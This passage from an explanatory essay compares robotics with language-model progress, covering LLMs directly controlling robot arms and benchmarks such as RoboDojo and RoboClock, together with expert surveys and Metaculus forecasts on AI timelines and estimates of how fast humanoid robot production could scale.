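*Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much more success with the same model on real arms. Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight setups, which included assembling parts, flipping dice and folding towels. Most setups had ten trials. The model could write and run its own programs, measure distances with a depth camera and take up to two hours. In RoboDojo it had no depth readings and at most 100 turns. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but the tools and time allowed here probably explain much of the improvement.

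They also made the robot very slow. Successful runs took 11 to 51 minutes on average and cost $7 to $24 in model fees. Folding a towel took longest, at 51 minutes, while Sunday's trained robot folds a garment in a little over two minutes. A version that grouped several movements into one request cut the averages to between 4 and 17 minutes on the five setups where Jia and colleagues tried it. In one 49-minute assembly run, planning and reasoning took 68% of the time, so the run would have lasted about 15 minutes even if both had been instant.

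Jia and colleagues also tested ASPIRE, a method in which Astra writes a program in advance and the robot runs it unchanged. The program for building a block pyramid worked in all 25 simulated trials but in only one of ten on the real robot. When Astra could look at the result of each movement and revise its plan, it built the pyramid in all ten real trials.

### A doubling time of 54 days

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly direct control is improving. The title refers to a 2019 essay by computer scientist Richard Sutton arguing that general methods backed by more computation eventually beat specialised designs. Leet and colleagues tested nine language models, some at several speed and reasoning settings, on a real two-armed robot. Each model attempted six tasks 20 times: stacking bowls, storing objects in a safe, sorting objects,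 capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing up bottles.

Each trial lasted at most 40 actions, and models earned credit for partial progress. For example, putting one of three objects in the safe earned 25%, and a model kept that credit even if it later undid the step. GPT-6 Astra graded all the trials from video, including its own. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest mean score, 48.4%, which was 0.13 percentage points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

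To estimate the trend, Leet and colleagues took each model and setting that had set a record when it came out, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the score against the release date:

log₂ S(t) = a + t / T

S is the mean score, t is the date in days, a is a constant and T is the doubling time, estimated at 53.9 days. Resampling the trials 20,000 times gave a 95% interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days. The estimates fall into two clusters because the top model's lead is so small. Gemini 4 Argon set a record in 45% of the resamples, which gave doubling times of about 53 days. Estimates from the rest centred on 42 days. Leaving out any one record gave a doubling time between 44.3 and 61.1 days.

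The evidence for fast improvement between July and October is therefore fairly strong, but scores can't keep doubling for long because they are capped at 100%. The October record of 48.4% is 1.05 doublings below that cap. If scores kept doubling every 53.9 days, they would reach 100% about eight weeks after the record, before the end of 2026. The results on one task make that unlikely. In 180 attempts at standing up the bottles, models stood one bottle up six times and never stood up two. The bottles were close to the limit of the arms' reach, and the interface restricted how far the grippers could tilt. If models scored 100% on the other five tasks and zero on this one, the mean would be 83%.

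The score also reflects both a model's ability and how efficiently it uses its actions. Models rarely got stuck, and most trials ended because the model ran out of actions or made a mistake it couldn't undo, such as knocking an object off the table. Two of the weaker models closed the gripper on nothing in about 60% of their attempts to grasp, compared with 32% to 39% for three of the stronger ones. A higher limit on actions would almost certainly have raised every model's score. Doubling the score therefore means getting about twice as far through the same six tasks in 40 actions. This isn't comparable to doubling METR's time horizon, which has no maximum and covers increasingly long tasks.

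Speed and cost also improved, but in different models. The fastest setting of GPT-6 Astra completed 54 subtasks an hour, 4.4 times July's best, at $4.51 per subtask. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cost only $0.38 per subtask, about a sixth of July's lowest, but took more than four minutes on each. Gemini 4 Argon, the top scorer, was the slowest at seven subtasks an hour. Its reasoning sometimes took so long, with the arms held out, that a motor overheated and the trial ended early.

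### When the clock keeps running

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *RoboClock* that the best result on RoboDojo had reached 68.87% by November. They argue that such benchmarks overstate how well slow systems perform, because the simulation usually pauses while a model computes its response. Their benchmark has 60 simulated tasks with time limits, such as pressing an emergency stop within a few seconds of a warning. They scored each model once with the simulation paused while the model computed its response and once with the simulation still running. The main results use the most generous time limits.

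| Model | Success in time, world paused | Success in time, world running |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18.2% | 8.2% |
| π0.5, trained on 45 of the tasks | 10.3% | 8.3% |

Gemini lost less than Astra because it typically needed three turns for a successful attempt, while Astra needed six. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, the best of the trained models, lost little because it responds within milliseconds. π0.5 nearly tied with Gemini but was much worse at transferring to new tasks. Zhao and colleagues trained it on 45 of the tasks and held back 15, and it succeeded only on tasks among those 45. Gemini had no robot training for any of the tasks.

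Even on familiar tasks, π0.5 had partly memorised the timing. In a separate test on laboratory tasks, Zhao and colleagues made the events the robot had to react to happen later than in training. Success fell from 50% to 10.5%, mostly because the robot moved too early. When they changed the instructed wait in another task from 12 to 15 seconds, the robot still acted at almost exactly the old time.

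Faster computing would recover most of what the language models lost. When Zhao and colleagues simulated faster text generation for Astra, its success rate rose from 5.7% at 35 tokens (word fragments) per second to 18.0% at 3,000. That is close to its 19.0% with the world paused, so speed alone can't raise it much more. Legged robots need an even larger speed-up. According to Berman and colleagues, balancing one requires about 83 decisions a second, while current language models make less than one every two seconds.

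People teleoperating the same simulated robot completed every task and met the time limits in 96% of runs. The arms, grippers and cameras were therefore good enough for this work, and the shortfall comes from the software that controls them. Physical Intelligence's results support this conclusion. The company's robot turned a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras, although Holson had assumed both tasks would require force sensors.

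However, a simulation leaves out much of what makes real hardware difficult. RoboClock simplifies physical processes, compresses some time scales, and doesn't model how real arms sag, overheat and break. Leet and colleagues found that every model struggled with sagging arms and misleading camera angles. Some tasks also exceed what a particular robot can do. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and its robot could peel an orange only with a tool. The 96% shows that hardware isn't what limits robots on these 60 tasks, but that conclusion doesn't extend to cooking or plumbing, where no comparable test with human operators exists.

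### Could progress in language models carry over to robots?

In August 2026, shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, Amelia Michael argued that progress in language models had so far had little effect on robotics. Many robot models contain a small vision-language model that identifies objects and interprets instructions. Physical Intelligence's π0 used one with 3 billion parameters, far smaller than a leading language model. Once that component can recognise the cup on the table, a better one does little to help the robot pick it up.

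Michael thought this could change abruptly above some threshold of capability. Language models might control robots themselves or direct trained robot models. They might also improve how engineers train robots, by building realistic simulations, extracting movements from existing video or inventing better methods. Any of these could bypass the slow collection of robot data, so forecasts based on robotics scaling laws could be far too pessimistic. But Michael also noted that robots may need real-world data that reasoning can't replace, that coding agents hadn't yet sped up robotics dramatically, and that ordinary robot models might become good enough first.

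The jump from 0.9% for GPT-5.5 to 22.5% for Astra on RoboDojo could be the threshold she described, but steady improvement can also look sudden when a score counts only complete successes. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes the task in 0.6% of attempts. At 85% per step, it completes the task in 20% of attempts. Berman and colleagues had already seen newer models reach and grasp objects more often while full success stayed rare, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was gradual.

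Direct robot control is now closely tied to progress in language models, since each new model can serve as a robot controller on the day it comes out. That matters less for robotics as a whole while trained robot models remain better at precise and fast work. Two papers from November try to combine the strengths of the two kinds of model. *Next-Manip* (2026) uses a small classifier to decide when the language model should take over from a fast trained model. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) addresses the handover from the language model to the trained model, which is reliable only if the language model has left the robot in a position from which the trained model can finish.

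Early evidence also suggests that language models can supply training data. Jia and colleagues collected 5,658 successful simulated runs by Astra and used them to train Qwen3.6, a much smaller open-weight model. Its success rate rose from 0.8% to 57.5% on one simulated benchmark and from 8.3% to 62.3% on another, and none of the test tasks were in the training data. No one had to teleoperate a robot to produce the recordings. If the method works as well on physical robots, it would ease the data shortage in the way Michael suggested. But it can only produce recordings of tasks Astra can already do, and Astra succeeded on 4% of RoboDojo's precision tasks. For that kind of work, robots will still need data from people or from their own practice.

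## What expert surveys and forecasts say about the gap

Estimates of when robotics will catch up with language and reasoning AI come mostly from surveys of AI researchers and from forecasting sites. In one large survey from ten years ago, respondents expected robotics to advance before mathematics, but the opposite happened.

### Scoring the 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of those contacted, 352 (21%) responded. In May and June 2016, they estimated when 32 milestones would become feasible for AI, with each milestone assigned to a random group of at least 24 people. The essayist Scott Alexander lists the median dates beside those from a 2022 repeat of the survey in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers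 in autumn 2023 and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Error of the 2016 date so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–22 | 2027 | By 2033 | Over 5 years too optimistic |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 2027 | By 2033 | Under a year |
| Beat the best runners over 5 km | 2026 | 2032 | By 2033 | Under a year |
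| Match the top Putnam competitors | 2051 | 2027 | By 2033 | At least 25 years too pessimistic |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | About 40 years too pessimistic |

Laundry robots are now reliable but still much slower than the best people. Survey respondents estimated when a task would be feasible, and the 2023 survey counted a task as feasible if a well-funded lab could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. If no robot can do a task yet, that could therefore mean nobody has tried to build one. Lack of effort doesn't explain why laundry robots are still slow, because several well-funded companies have made laundry their first product.

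The forecasts for mathematics erred in the other direction, giving dates that were too late. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) discusses its author's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer the author thought the prediction had clearly failed, but then decided that the case was more ambiguous. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which leaves little doubt that it can handle very difficult theorems. However, the milestone in Grace (2017) involves selecting theorems as well as proving them, and the Riemann hypothesis was already a famous problem. Even if AI took until 2030 to choose its own problems well, the forecast would be 36 years too late. The Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, is much easier than research.

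The forecast dates for Lego and running were both in 2026, so neither can be wrong by much yet. The Lego date looks less likely to be right, because robots were still far from assembling flat-pack furniture in February.

In 2016, the researchers expected robots to fold laundry about 45 years before AI proved publishable theorems, but the theorems came first. They made similar mistakes about other tasks. Grace notes that respondents put only four of the 32 milestones more than ten years away under every wording of the question. Those four, none of which needs a robot, were the Putnam, proving publishable theorems, writing a bestselling story and translating a new language from a single parallel text. The answers about jobs had the same pattern. North American respondents expected surgeons' work to become automatable in 41 years and AI researchers' work in 124. European respondents said 46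 and 80 years, and Asian respondents said 31 and 109.

The respondents were professionals in the field, and Moravec had published his observation 28 years earlier, yet they seem to have judged tasks by how hard they are for people. Alexander suggests that they placed easy-sounding milestones about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away and hard ones about fifty, whatever the state of the technology.

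The 2022 survey fits this suggestion for robots. Researchers expected laundry folding in five and a half years when surveyed in 2016, and in five years when surveyed in 2022. The 5 km race was forecast to be ten years away both times. Forecasts for mathematics changed much more, falling from 35 years to five for the Putnam and from 50 to 15 for publishable theorems. So the researchers did respond to news about mathematics, but they still couldn't predict which milestones would come next. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected milestones to fall and the order in which they fell.

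A year later, in 2023, forecasters still expected AI to wire a house before it could do advanced mathematics. Grace and colleagues report a combined forecast of 17 years, or 2040, for installing the electrical wiring in a new home, 22 years for proving publishable theorems, and 27 years for solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. That order was wrong, because AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, after three years, and no robot is close to wiring a house.

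### Why 2047 and 2116 don't measure the lag

In the 2023 survey's best-known result, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2116. The 69 years between these dates are not an estimate of how long robots will need to catch up with software.

In the survey, *high-level machine intelligence* means that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* means that, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. Both definitions include physical work, so a lag in robotics can't explain why respondents gave full automation a later date. Machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job, so the two dates ought to be about the same. The 2016 respondents were just as inconsistent,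 forecasting 45 years for all tasks and 122 for all jobs.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the difference. One of their suggestions is that people think of physical manipulation when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". If that were the whole explanation, the 69 years would be a crude estimate of the robotics lag. But the survey also asked respondents to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, and the most common answers were in computing and mathematics, with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences, with 77. Healthcare, management and the arts completed the top five. Respondents who were thinking of physical manipulation would presumably have named manual jobs such as plumbing. Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have pictured actual adoption despite instructions to consider only feasibility, or that thinking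 through particular jobs first may have made them more cautious.

Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. Half the respondents gave the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 or 50 years. A consistent forecaster would give equivalent answers to both questions, but for high-level machine intelligence, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Since rewording the question can double the forecast, this method is too imprecise to measure a lag of a few years.

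### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, surveys a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel answered in April and May, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

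This definition excludes robots, so its date can't measure how far behind they are. Subtracting that date from the 2023 survey's doesn't measure the gap either. The AI researchers in that survey expected machines to outperform people at everything, including physical work, by 2047. The institute's experts expected machines to outperform most professionals at desk work alone by 2050. Those dates would have robots catching up three years before the software, which mainly reflects that different people were answering different questions.

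The panel has also underestimated the speed of progress in software. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened a year after the paper was published. In spring 2026, the experts' median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a horizon of 3.1 hours.

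The institute has covered robotics in a separate wave of questions. Its earlier scenarios for 2030 bundled robotics with other abilities into slow, moderate and rapid progress, so panelists who expected highly capable software but clumsy robots had no matching option. In a discussion of *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a critic objected that the scenario meant as a baseline assumed contested abilities. For comparison, the critic cited a panel from 2020 and 2021 that expected 47% of dishwashing time to be automated within ten years. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots, thought general-purpose household humanoids were about a decade away.

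*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) documents that the institute's survey asked what percentage of panelists would pick each scenario at the end of 2030. The institute then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 25% for rapid while believing the chance is zero. After the criticism, the institute revised both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

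#### Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus comes closer to isolating the physical part of the gap, because only one of its two AGI questions requires a robot. The weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), covers tasks such as school exams, ambiguous sentences and video games. The stronger one, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, adds harder tests of knowledge and programming. According to the Longterm Wiki, it also requires the system to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent.

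| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The difference nearly halved in nine months. By early December the date for general AI had moved forward again, to April 2030. The model car requirement accounts for only part of the difference, because the stronger question also requires a tougher Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. The forecasts also vary widely. In June the middle half of Metaculus forecasts for general AI ran from March 2029 to June 2041. A robot that can build one kind of model car may be no use in a kitchen, so the question could resolve well before robots are good at manual work in general.

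Another question, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, asks about a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs under $20,000. In July its 112 forecasters gave this a 74% chance. The price requirement is easier to meet than the learning requirement, and the forecasters listed as one reason for their estimate that many robots already cost less than $20,000. The learning requirement depends on what counts as learning a task, and a robot that learned to fold a towel but failed one time in three might qualify.

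A much stricter question on Metaculus is when general-purpose robots will be able to build a small house on their own. The estimate is August 2032, eight years before AI researchers in 2023 expected a robot to do just the wiring. Only 16 people had made a forecast. Their earlier date may reflect what they learned from the past three years, or the question may have attracted people with a particular interest in robots.

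### From a working robot to millions of them

Roboticists as a group haven't been much more cautious than other AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh in which roboticists' median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2065 and AI experts' was 2061. Individual forecasts vary more, and Benjie Holson's forecast for his household challenges proved too cautious.

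Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, expects a long wait for a different reason. He argues that making a technology work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers, and that people wrongly assume supply chains, deployment and customer support will require little effort. His example is Waymo, whose cars are still a small share of those in San Francisco. One of them left him somewhere other than his house after he spent more than 20 minutes with customer support. Brooks's argument is about when robots will change the economy, which can be long after a robot can first do a job.

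In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate the wait between those two dates. Companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output has been doubling every six months and would reach about 75 million a year by 2031 at that rate. Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend, because the starting number is tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work.

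The part most likely to run short is the *reducer*, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers, the type that suits load-bearing joints. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nothing else used them. A skilful hand with dozens of motors could triple the number of reducers per robot, which would make the shortage worse. Building a new factory takes six to nine months at best in China, and usually two years or more in the West.

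Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become good enough for most manual work and that demand surges at the end of 2027. They judge that factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Money might not be the obstacle, since forecasters on Metaculus in December gave an 80% chance that some company or state would launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031.

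Software has no comparable delay, because a lab can copy a finished model almost at once. Some robots could benefit from a new model nearly as fast, since manufacturers already make about 570,000 robotic arms a year and language models have controlled ordinary arms without new hardware. But billions of people do physical work. If factories made 10 million humanoids in 2031 and doubled their output every year, the total would pass one billion in 2037, ten years after the robots became good enough. Robots that helped to build other robots would shorten the wait, but Denain and Rivière leave this effect out of their estimates.
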